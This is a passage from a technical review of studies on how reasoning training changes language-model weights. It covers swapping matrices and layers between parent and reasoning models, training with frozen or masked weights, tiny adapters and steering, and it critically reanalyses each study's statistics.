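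So the output projection did move unusually far, but much of the movement is probably the uniform growth of about 40% that He and Cao measured in four of these models. The same growth may explain why the output projection had two peaks when Shao and Wu plotted the relative change of individual weights, while every other type of matrix had a single peak around zero. Multiplying every weight by 1.4 would shift a peak from zero to +0.4.

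### Copying matrices into the 1.5B parent

Shao and Wu then copied one group of matrices at a time from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested the results on AIME 2024:

| Model | Score | Problems solved (of 30) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 6.7% | 2 | 2,421 |
| Parent with copied output projection | 20.0% | 6 | 5,418 |
| Parent with copied query, key and value matrices | 0% | 0 | 2,058 |
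| Parent with copied feed-forward matrices | 0% | 0 | 15,532 |
| Distilled model | 23.3% | 7 | 11,892 |

The model with the copied output projection reasoned correctly through several problems that the parent had failed, although the researchers had expected any such hybrid to produce nonsense. The model with the copied query, key and value matrices wrote fluent but wrong solutions, and the one with the copied feed-forward matrices repeated the same few words.

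The hybrid solved four more problems than its parent. The standard error is about 5 percentage points for the parent's score and 7 for the hybrid's. A sign test is more precise because it uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. The evidence for an improvement would be strongest if the hybrid solved the parent's two problems and four others. Even then, two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. There is stronger evidence that the swaps differ from each other. The output-projection hybrid solved six problems and each of the other hybrids solved none, which would happen by chance about one time in 32.

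The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the parent solved only two problems, so almost any disturbance could bring it down to none. The swaps also differ greatly in size, since the feed-forward matrices hold most of the model's weights. Replacing them leaves a small part of the parent combined with a large part of another model.

Shao and Wu don't report two further controls that would help. The first is to multiply the parent's own output projection by 1.36, the growth factor for this model, without copying anything. If that also produced longer answers and more correct ones, the copied directions would matter less than the stronger attention output. The second is the reverse swap, putting the parent's output projection into the distilled model.

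The improvement also disappeared at 7B. Copying the output projection still made answers longer and did not reduce accuracy, but it brought no notable gain on hard maths problems. Shao and Wu attribute this to the normalisation layers, whose weights differ much more between parent and distilled model at larger sizes. A copied matrix may work badly when the layers around it are on a different scale.

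If that were the whole problem, copying the normalisation weights as well should have fixed it. Shao and Wu tried this, and the hybrid still failed to reason. They suggest that the parent's remaining matrices were incompatible with the new normalisation weights. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any failed swap.

### Training with most modules frozen

Training the parts together avoids the mismatch. Shao and Wu fine-tuned the 32B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct for five passes on s1K, a set of 1,000 worked solutions, and froze different modules in each run. The normalisation layers stayed trainable in every run, as did the embeddings and output head, because training didn't converge when those two were frozen. In testing, they twice stopped the model from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait", a method from the project that created s1K.

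| Model | Trained modules, besides normalisation | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | None (original model) | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| 32B | Embeddings and head | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| 32B | The same plus output projection | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 32B | The same plus query, key and value | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| 32B | All | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |
| 14B | None (original model) | 13.3% | 81.0% | 44.9% |
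| 14B | Embeddings and head | 13.3% | 72.2% | 41.4% |
| 14B | The same plus output projection | 26.6% | 84.8% | 48.5% |
| 14B | The same plus query, key and value | 23.3% | 85.4% | 49.0% |
| 14B | All | 26.6% | 87.2% | 53.0% |

On AIME, the 32B model with a trained output projection solved 11 of the 30 problems, up from 5 and the same number as the fully trained model. Training only the output projection updated about a tenth of the weights and ran more than three times as many steps per second. This is useful in practice even if the output projection has no special connection to reasoning.

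AIME is also the least precise of the three tests, with a standard error of about 9 points at this score. The results were different on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The 32B model answered 96 correctly before training, 103 after training with the output projection, and 117 after full training. The partial run therefore achieved a third of the full gain, compared with about three-quarters on MATH-500. For the 14B model, the shares were 44% on GPQA and 61% on MATH-500. The 14-question gap on GPQA wouldn't be conclusive by itself, but full training scored higher on both of these larger tests at both model sizes.

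Shao and Wu noticed that the training loss fell more smoothly when they trained only the output projection than when they trained the whole model. They took this as a sign that the partly trained model learned to reason while the fully trained model memorised the examples. However, the fully trained model scored higher on new problems, which counts against their interpretation.

The embeddings and head complicate the result too. At 32B they contain nearly as many weights as the output projection. Training them without the output projection lowered MATH-500 by 8 points, so they can't by themselves explain the improvement. But the successful run trained them together with the output projection, and Shao and Wu report no result for the output projection alone.

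Every run that clearly improved reasoning trained the output projection. Shao and Wu never froze it while training the query matrices or one of the feed-forward matrices, so their experiment shows that the output projection is a good module to train, but not that it is better than others. They also don't report how much each module's weights changed in the fully trained model, which would have shown whether the output projection stands out in distillation runs other than DeepSeek's.

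### Disabling modules

The fourth test concerns ordinary conversation. Shao and Wu disabled one type of matrix in layers 5 to 30 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, by setting its weights to zero or replacing them with random numbers, and judged the text the model produced. Disabling the query, key or any feed-forward matrices made the model write nonsense. With the output projection disabled, it could still write a sensible paragraph about the importance of reading books. They conjecture that the output projection handles reasoning while the other modules handle conversation.

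The attention formula suggests a simpler explanation. Setting W_v to zero leaves W_o with only zeros to multiply, so attention adds nothing to the main data stream, just as when W_o itself is zero. The two tests are therefore the same intervention, and both left conversation intact. Setting W_q or W_k to zero instead makes every matching score zero, so each token receives a plain average over all the tokens it can see, and W_o passes that average on. The results suggest that the model can hold a simple conversation without attention in those layers, but not with wrong attention. They don't separate the effect of the output projection from that of the rest of attention.

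The evidence is also thin, since the published results cover a single conversation, though Shao and Wu say others followed similar patterns. Because the question was about conversation, the test can't show that disabling the output projection damages reasoning more than disabling another module would.

### No standout module after reinforcement learning

All of Shao and Wu's evidence comes from models that learned by imitation. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning spreads its changes almost evenly across the types of matrix, so no type is an obvious candidate to copy. *PRISM* (2026) adds that the small differences between types hardly depend on a model's earlier training. In Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, the share of weights that reinforcement learning changed in each type of matrix differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between versions with and without an extra training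 stage beforehand.

A model doesn't need a larger output projection to learn to reason better, either. In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR while holding the singular values of the trained matrices fixed, so none of those matrices could grow by 40%. The model still improved, and after 400 updates it scored 2.2 points higher than one trained in the usual way. When they restored the parent's singular values in a model that had gone through more than 3,000 RLVR updates, it kept most of its gains. A larger output projection may still help distilled models reason.

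### Middle and late layers in visual reasoning

Researchers can also swap whole layers. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They used three public training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual, each with one checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning and another after reinforcement learning. They divided each model's 28 layers into early, middle and late thirds.

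They first located vision and reasoning in the original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. To find where it used visual information, they swapped the internal data for two images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects, and checked at which layers this changed the answer. Simple recognition depended mostly on early layers, while reading text and counting also depended on middle ones. To find where it reasoned, they skipped one layer at a time during maths problems, and skipping late layers caused the most errors.

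Supervised training and reinforcement learning both changed the weights in the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, the changes after reinforcement learning were more concentrated in a few strong directions. But the comparison subtracts the base model's weights from those of each trained checkpoint, so the reinforcement learning result may include changes from the earlier supervised stage.

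The swaps avoid that problem because they combine the checkpoints from immediately before and after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues copied every combination of thirds from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. The table gives the change in percentage points, calculated from their scores. "Linking" is the share of visual maths problems that a model solved both from the image and from a written description of it. "Text maths" is accuracy on MATH-500. Each cell lists OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual in that order:

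| Thirds copied | Linking | Text maths |
|---|---|---|
| Early | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |
| Early and middle | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Early and late | 0, +11, −5 | −5, +12, +7 |
| Middle and late | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| All (the later checkpoint) | +6, +8, +3 | 0, +2, +7 |

Copying the middle and late thirds was the only partial swap that improved all six results, and Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes its transferable improvements in those layers. But copying the early and middle thirds did about as well on average, with a slightly larger gain in linking (4.7 points against 4.0) and a slightly smaller one in text maths (2.3 against 2.7). The largest single gain, 19 points, came from copying only the early layers of MMR1, which put the hybrid 17 points above the fully trained model.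 This suggests that something other than reasoning, perhaps the format or length of answers, affects these scores.

Li and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner with one third of the layers frozen at a time. They report that freezing the late layers removes the gains, but their scores don't fit this claim well. Text maths rose from 26% to 34% both in the ordinary run and with the late layers frozen, and to 38%, the best result, with the middle layers frozen. Linking rose from 21% to 29% in the ordinary run and to 27% with the late layers frozen. The clearest loss was in vision, which fell from 34% to 25% with the middle layers frozen.

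These were small runs, with four answers per problem and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The starting checkpoint scored 26% on text maths here but 78% in the swapping experiment, so the two experiments must have tested it under very different conditions. The study gives some support to the idea that changes in the middle and late layers are enough for part of the improvement, but it doesn't show that those changes are necessary.

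### Better controls for swaps

A swap is easier to interpret if the researchers also copy equally large blocks from elsewhere, as Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) did with six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They compared the activations of each base model and its reasoning version on maths problems, and chose a run of neighbouring layers where the relations between activations had shifted most. These made up 15% to 35% of the model's layers. They then copied all the weights in those layers from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model from the same set.

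Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by an average of 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6), though two of the six models got slightly worse. The interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects repeated runs on the same 30 problems. The comparison with other positions is more convincing. Blocks of the same width that didn't overlap the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average, and the chosen block beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test.

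Lee and colleagues also tested whether the largest weight changes mark the most useful layers. They found almost no correlation between how much a layer's weights had changed, relative to their original size, and how much its activations had shifted (the median was −0.014). In all 18 combinations, a copied block placed where the weights had changed most did worse than the block chosen from activations. This is good evidence against the general assumption that the parts of a model that change most matter most, though it doesn't refute Shao and Wu, who compared types of matrix rather than layers.

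They also checked whether longer answers explain the gains, which is a concern for Shao and Wu's swap as well. They forced five of the unmodified models to keep generating text past the point where they would have stopped. The models with copied layers still did better on both AIME exams in four of the five cases. On an easier set of 87 problems, the unmodified models with forced longer answers did better in two cases. Length probably explains some of the gains, but not all.

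Even a well-controlled swap doesn't show that a model depends on the copied part. Lee and colleagues copied six layers from a medical model into its instruction-tuned parent, which raised the parent's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. But putting the parent's versions of those layers into the medical model left its score about the same, at 73.8% compared with 73.0% before. The medical model's other layers evidently contained enough of what it had learned to maintain its score.

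A failed swap is even harder to interpret, because a copied matrix has to work with the receiving model's inputs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a small part of a model develops during training, distinguishes copying weights from copying activations. Copied weights compute a new output from the receiving model's inputs, while copied activations give it the finished output directly. Doing both would help explain the failure at 7B. If the distilled model's attention outputs improved the parent's reasoning but its output projection weights did not, the likely problem would be the inputs to those weights. If neither helped, the improvement probably depends on changes elsewhere in the model.

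## Training only selected weights

Researchers can test whether changing a small set of weights is enough for a model to learn to reason by choosing those weights in advance and retraining with the rest frozen. Counting or decomposing ΔW doesn't test this, because it only shows where the weights changed in an ordinary run.

Shao and Wu did this with whole types of matrix. A mask can select individual weights instead. It contains a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for every other weight, and the training program multiplies each gradient by the matching entry:

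masked gradient = m ⊙ ∇L

Here m is the mask and ∇L is the list of gradients. A weight whose mask entry is 0 never receives a gradient, so it keeps its starting value.

### Retraining the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way, made a mask with a 1 for every weight that had changed, and trained again from the parent model with the same data, settings and number of updates. They did this for Tulu 3 8B with DPO and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRIME.

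The masked models did at least as well as the fully trained ones. With PRIME, the masked model solved 72.2% of MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one. With DPO, the masked model averaged 41.9% over five tests of logic, science and maths, compared with 40.3%. The lead on MATH-500 is only 12 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so we can safely conclude only that freezing the other weights did no harm.

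The masked and fully trained models also had nearly the same weights. At a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. But much of this match was guaranteed, because the weights outside the mask hardly changed in the full run and were frozen in the masked run. The released DPO and PRIME models share 81.4% and 77.0% of their weights with the models they were fine-tuned from. If the runs in this experiment left similar shares unchanged, roughly 68% of the weights inside the mask matched for DPO and 59% for PRIME.

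At a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all the weights matched. However, the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a weight would typically need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. The untrained parent might have passed this test nearly as well.

These masks also require a finished first run, and freezing weights that ended that run at their starting values removes little from the second run. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report results for a random mask of the same size, which would have shown whether it matters which weights are selected.

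### Masks drawn from the parent

Zhu and colleagues chose their masks before any training. Their theory predicts that RLVR avoids principal weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each parent matrix, and that small weights change easily. Both groups can be identified from the parent alone. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO under five masks and averaged its accuracy over MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems:

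| Weights trained | Share of weights | Average after 320 steps | Average after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 58.6% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74.0% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest scores at both points. KL divergence from the parent model also grew most slowly in this run. The run that trained non-principal and small weights followed the KL curve of full training most closely. Zhu and colleagues take this to confirm that their theory can identify the useful weights without training.

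The differences in accuracy are small, though. The random mask scored only 0.9 points below the theory-based mask of the same size after 320 steps, and 1.5 points below after 500. Zhu and colleagues report one result per mask and no variation across seeds, so these gaps could be partly due to chance.

Rounding may also have held back the principal weights, because it hides small changes to large weights. The principal-only run was still improving between steps 320 and 500, so these weights may be slow to start. Repeating the run at a higher learning rate would help settle this.

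Zhu and colleagues varied the learning rate in a related experiment comparing two methods. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank matrix added to them. PiSSA is a variant that trains the strongest directions in the original weights. On the same distilled model and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, PiSSA had no clear advantage over LoRA, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates. This suggests that RLVR is less stable when it trains those directions, though it doesn't show that the model can't learn that way.

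### Random masks

If only certain weights could support reasoning, training a small random selection should fail. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested this by training a random 1% of the entries in each matrix and freezing the rest. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can learn just as well by itself. In the original version, researchers have to search for that subnetwork.

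The experiments used GRPO on three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family:

| Model | Training task | Test | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Sorting names alphabetically | Same task | 150 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | GSM8K and MATH-500 | 100 |

Adewuyi and colleagues tried 20 masks, and nearly all of them matched or beat full training. They plot the scores but give no exact figures. Any two masks shared only about 1% of their weights, as expected for random draws. Results stayed close to those of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights (770,000 in the largest model) but fell sharply at 0.01%.

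The location of the weights still mattered somewhat. When Adewuyi and colleagues trained the same number of weights in only the first layer or only the last, the models did worse than with weights chosen at random from all layers. Masked runs also collapsed more often than full ones.

The smaller masks needed much higher learning rates. Full training used 10⁻⁶, the 1% masks used 10⁻⁴, and the 0.1% masks used 10⁻³. This might be because each weight has to move farther when fewer weights are trained. Suppose 100 weights contribute equally to an output that has to rise by 1. Training can move all of them by 0.01, or any one of them by 1.

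The same reasoning may explain the failure at 0.01%. Training so few weights would require a learning rate of about 0.01, so a weight of 0.02 could change by half its size in a single step. This may also explain why the random mask in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues fell slightly behind full training, since they trained fewer weights but kept the learning rate the same.

Adewuyi and colleagues offer a more formal explanation. They argue that each RLVR step affects the model's behaviour through only a few directions, each spread over many weights. A random sample of weights could then reproduce almost any useful step, as long as it contains more weights than there are directions. They estimate about 44 such directions in the 0.5B model, based on the gradients of 150 training steps.

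That estimate is weak support for the theory, because 150 gradients can't span more than 150 directions, however many the model uses. Performance also fell sharply when only about 49,000 weights were trainable, even though that is over a thousand times the estimated number of directions. The experiments are good evidence that many different selections of weights work, but the theory doesn't yet predict how many weights are needed.

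### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer numbers, but not by selecting individual weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U and V contain the two strongest directions of the parent's weight matrix, and Σ contains their singular values. Each P is a fixed random 2×2 matrix. Only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on are trained, and many weight matrices can share them. If the whole model uses 13 such numbers, they take up 26 bytes.

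They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of trained values. In a second experiment, they trained the model on harder maths problems:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
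| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. However, Morris and colleagues took the table's untrained and fully trained results from another team. The untrained model's GSM8K score is 88.2% in this table but 76% in the first experiment. This 12-point difference for the same model and test suggests that the prompt or answer format strongly affects the score, so part of the rise from 76% to 91% may come from better formatting.

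Each of the 13 trained numbers adjusts whole matrices, so nearly all of the weights in those matrices can change. The experiment shows that a few independent adjustments are enough for much of the improvement, but it doesn't identify any particular weights as responsible. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer.

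TinyLoRA also changes weights only along the parent's strongest directions, which Zhu and colleagues say RLVR avoids. RLVR may still avoid these directions when every weight is trainable. But a model can evidently learn from updates along them, so their absence from ΔW wouldn't mean they are useless for reasoning.

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT by the amount of information each gives the model. If the model writes four answers to a problem and each is marked right or wrong, the marks contain at most four bits of information. A worked solution contains far more, including many details of wording that don't affect whether it is correct, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of it. This is plausible, but only the reinforcement learning runs used the model's own answers, which could also explain the gap. SFT on the model's own correct answers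 would separate the two explanations.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which may be unusually easy to improve. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.8 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 24.6 points from correct ones. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B did not show this pattern. If almost any reward improves a Qwen model, it is less surprising that almost any mask does too. Repeating the mask experiments with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on learning from correct answers.

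### Sufficient and necessary weights

A set of weights is sufficient if training it alone produces the improvement, and necessary if training all the other weights cannot produce it. The successful mask experiments show that a set is sufficient. Testing whether it is necessary requires the reverse mask, which freezes that set and trains everything else.

The principal and non-principal masks come closest to testing whether particular weights are necessary, because each contains exactly the weights the other leaves out. Both runs were still improving between steps 320 and 500, so neither set seems to be necessary for all of the learning. The random masks are stronger evidence. Selections that share almost no weights work about equally well, so no particular 1% of the weights can be necessary.

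The small Qwen models learned even when training updated only a random subset of their weights, which also casts doubt on the idea that a model must change the same weights that full training changes. If full RLVR leaves 70% of the weights unchanged, about 70% of a random subset would be weights that full RLVR leaves alone. The weights that Mukherjee and colleagues identified are therefore probably one sufficient set among many, and the same may be true of the output projection.

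Changing the optimiser can also change the sufficient set. *Do We Need Adam?* reports that SGD changed far fewer weights than AdamW, that its changes had a much lower effective rank, and that its results were still competitive. The weights that change in an ordinary run therefore depend on how the developer trained the model as well as on what it learned, so the evidence doesn't justify calling them "the reasoning weights".

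### Six losses on the same data

Released models often differ in their parent, data and training method all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a difference in their weights. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, kept the parent and the source of the data fixed and varied the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A larger model wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 maths problems, and an automatic check marked them right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these solutions in six ways, using LoRA on the attention matrices only:

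| Loss | How it uses the solutions | Cosine with the SFT change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Copies all of them | 1 |
| RFT | Copies only the correct ones | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights each one by its reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Compares each one with the others for the same problem | 0.74 |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token | 0.57 |
| DPO | Contrasts correct and wrong solutions in pairs | 0.06 |

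SFT, RFT and RIFT changed the weights in almost the same direction, and their GSM8K scores were within a point of each other. Filtering out wrong solutions or weighting them differently therefore had little effect on the update. The data may partly explain this. Only about 1,800 pairs were available for DPO, which suggests that the four solutions to most problems were either all correct or all wrong. If most were correct, RFT had little to filter out.

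This may also explain the result for offline GRPO. The loss weights each solution by its reward minus the average for its problem, plus 0.1. When all four solutions are right, each gets a weight of 0.1, so training copies them as SFT does, only more weakly. When two are right and two are wrong, the weights are 0.6 and −0.4, and training pushes the model away from the wrong ones. Problems with both right and wrong solutions could produce the part of the GRPO change that is orthogonal to the SFT change. That part is 67% as large as the whole GRPO change, or about 45% by squared size, and was largest in the last few layers.

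The directions are nearly identical partly because all six runs started LoRA's added matrices from the same random numbers. When Nikolich and colleagues ran SFT twice with different seeds, the cosine between the two weight changes was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. The two changes still produced nearly the same output patterns, but in response to different input patterns. Mixing them did not raise the loss, so the models had probably learned much the same thing.

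The learning rate also affects the direction of the update. Raising it tenfold for SFT produced an update whose cosine similarity with the original was about 0.55. DPO's update was orthogonal to nearly all the others, but DPO also used a learning rate ten times lower than the other losses and about forty times fewer examples, so the loss may not account for all of the difference.

The parent model scored 94.0% on GSM8K. The other five losses lowered this to between 87% and 88%, while DPO, whose update was about thirteen times smaller, left it almost unchanged at 93.5%. DPO's higher score after training is therefore not evidence that it taught the model more.

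Nikolich and colleagues also trained the same parent with ordinary GRPO, in which the model writes its own solutions. The cosine with SFT was 0.025, compared with 0.74 for the offline version. They conclude that the source of the solutions matters more than GRPO's way of comparing them. Their conclusion fits the earlier evidence on familiar text, but the two versions also differed in learning rate and number of steps.

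The updates from the online runs didn't share a direction with each other, either. The cosine between the GRPO update and one from DAPO, which also trained on the model's own solutions, was −0.16. A low cosine with an SFT model therefore isn't enough to identify an update as reinforcement learning.

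## From changed weights to changed computation

A list of changed weights doesn't show what a model now does differently. In Zhu and colleagues' rotation experiment, for example, almost every number in two matrices changed but the model's output stayed the same. The size of a change isn't a reliable guide either. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small image-recognition network on handwritten digits in many ways, then measured how much it had forgotten about recognising clothes. The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured size. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs explained 96%.

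The effect of a weight change depends on the input. Interpreting even the small rank-one ΔW used earlier would require knowing what kind of text activates it and what later layers do with its output. A real reasoning model has hundreds of changed matrices with thousands of directions each, so researchers usually train a simpler stand-in for the change and study that instead.

### An adapter with 448 readings

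Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, kept the change simple from the start, instead of truncating a finished weight difference. They trained a rank-one LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which gave each attention and feed-forward matrix a single new direction. With seven matrices in each of 64 layers, that makes 448 directions. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many weights as the model. The training was supervised, on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and they compared the result with full fine-tuning:

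| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter fell three problems short of full fine-tuning on AIME and two questions short on GPQA, so the difference between 73% and 90% means little. The distillation also used a thousand examples, far fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000.

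Rank one makes each direction easy to monitor, because its response to a token is a single number. Ward and colleagues recorded this number for every token in the training data. For each direction, they gave a language model the 64 passages where the direction was most active and asked what the passages had in common. One direction responded to "Wait", another to single-letter variables, and another to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The directions responded more often than ordinary neurons in the feed-forward layers to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases typical of reasoning.

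Only 22% of the directions had one clear meaning. Ward and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the 448 numbers as a combination of a few features from a longer list. The language model classified 62% of the roughly 2,000 learned features as having a clear meaning. These included features for "Hmm", the word "is" used as an equals sign, and the formula for the volume of a sphere. Much of the adapter evidently responds to mathematical content rather than to reflection or checking.

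Removing all the adapter's attention parts lowered the adapted model's scores, but it still beat the original model. Removing all the feed-forward parts lowered the scores far more, taking one of the three below the original model's. This is in tension with the result of Shao and Wu, who also fine-tuned this model on 1,000 worked solutions but singled out the attention output projection. Perhaps several parts of the model can support the improvement, and training uses whichever ones it is allowed to change.

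The descriptions show when a direction is active but not what it does. Ward and colleagues tried to test this by pushing the model along individual directions, but the results were inconclusive. They often needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see any effect, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack regardless of what the direction was supposed to mean.

### The change in the feed-forward layers

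Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, started from finished reasoning models. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. In every layer of the reasoning model, they put back the parent's feed-forward block and trained an adapter to supply what was missing:

output = MLP_parent(h) + W_dec · ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

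Each feature pairs a row of W_enc, which detects a pattern in the input h, with the matching column of W_dec, which adds a vector to the output. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature stays off unless its pattern is present. The adapter was trained to reproduce the reasoning model's internal data and predictions with as few active features as possible. The 7B adapter studied most closely has about 229,000 features, of which an average of 1.4 are active per token.

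On text written by the distilled 7B model, the parent model ranked a different next token highest at 39.2% of positions. A hybrid with the reasoning model's attention and embeddings but the parent's feed-forward blocks differed from the distilled model at 28.5%. Adding an adapter reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features it could use. Retraining the feed-forward blocks directly reduced it to 8.5%, so the adapters worked nearly as well.

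At both 7B and 32B, the hybrid without an adapter also wrote answers that were only slightly longer and slightly more accurate than the parent's. It contained all of the reasoning model's output projections and the matching query, key and value matrices, so the changed output projections alone are not enough to make the parent reason at these sizes.

A language model sorted the 7B adapter's features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like general language features, and 37% responded to technical content in maths, science or code. About 9% were tied to reasoning behaviour, for example by making "Wait" more likely or by responding when the model revisits an assumption. Removing these reasoning features shortened the average answer from 7,216 tokens to about 2,800 and lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 52.3%. Accuracy fell slightly less when the technical features (1.7 points) or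 the general language features (2.7 points) were removed instead. Hu and colleagues stress that these two groups matter more for accuracy relative to their effect on length.

They then traced the distilled model's hesitation words to two groups of features, 4,812 that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" and 811 that respond to fixed formatting marks in the prompt. Together these are 2.5% of the adapter. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. The drop in "wait" was expected, since most of the features were chosen for promoting such words. More interestingly, accuracy held steady on three of four tests, though it fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, a difference of about two problems. Adding both groups to the hybrid restored the full frequency of "wait" and about three-quarters of the answer length,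 while adding either group alone did little.

In one example, the model had just reached the correct answer, 70, and "Wait" was still its most likely next word. The features promoting "Wait" received no meaningful input from the token "70", and no adapter feature appeared to check the answer. Distillation seems to have trained the model to produce "Wait" automatically in response to representations that the parent already had. The parent's layers might do some checking, but this method would not reveal it.

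### Steering the parent model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a method they call constructive model diffing to try to rebuild the reasoning model's behaviour from its parent. They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the parent's main data stream to make that kind of step more likely.

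The two models then run side by side. Where they prefer the same next token, that token goes into the answer. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's internal state determines the category, and the parent chooses the token while under the influence of that category's vector. The parent's weights never change. The table averages the share of the accuracy gain recovered over GSM8K, MATH-500 and a further set of competition problems:

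| Reasoning model | Training | Gain recovered | Tokens steered on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | −2% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | −3% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 19% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 20% | 23.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RLVR | 95% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RLVR | 81% | 4.9% |
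| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RLVR | 62% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RLVR | 68% | 12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RLVR | 20% | 22.7% |

The RLVR models average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but the average is 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

The 32B models make the fairest comparison because they share a base model and reach similar accuracy. On MATH-500, steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 61% to 82% when the RLVR model guided it, and to 66% when the distilled model did. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation also changes the skills.

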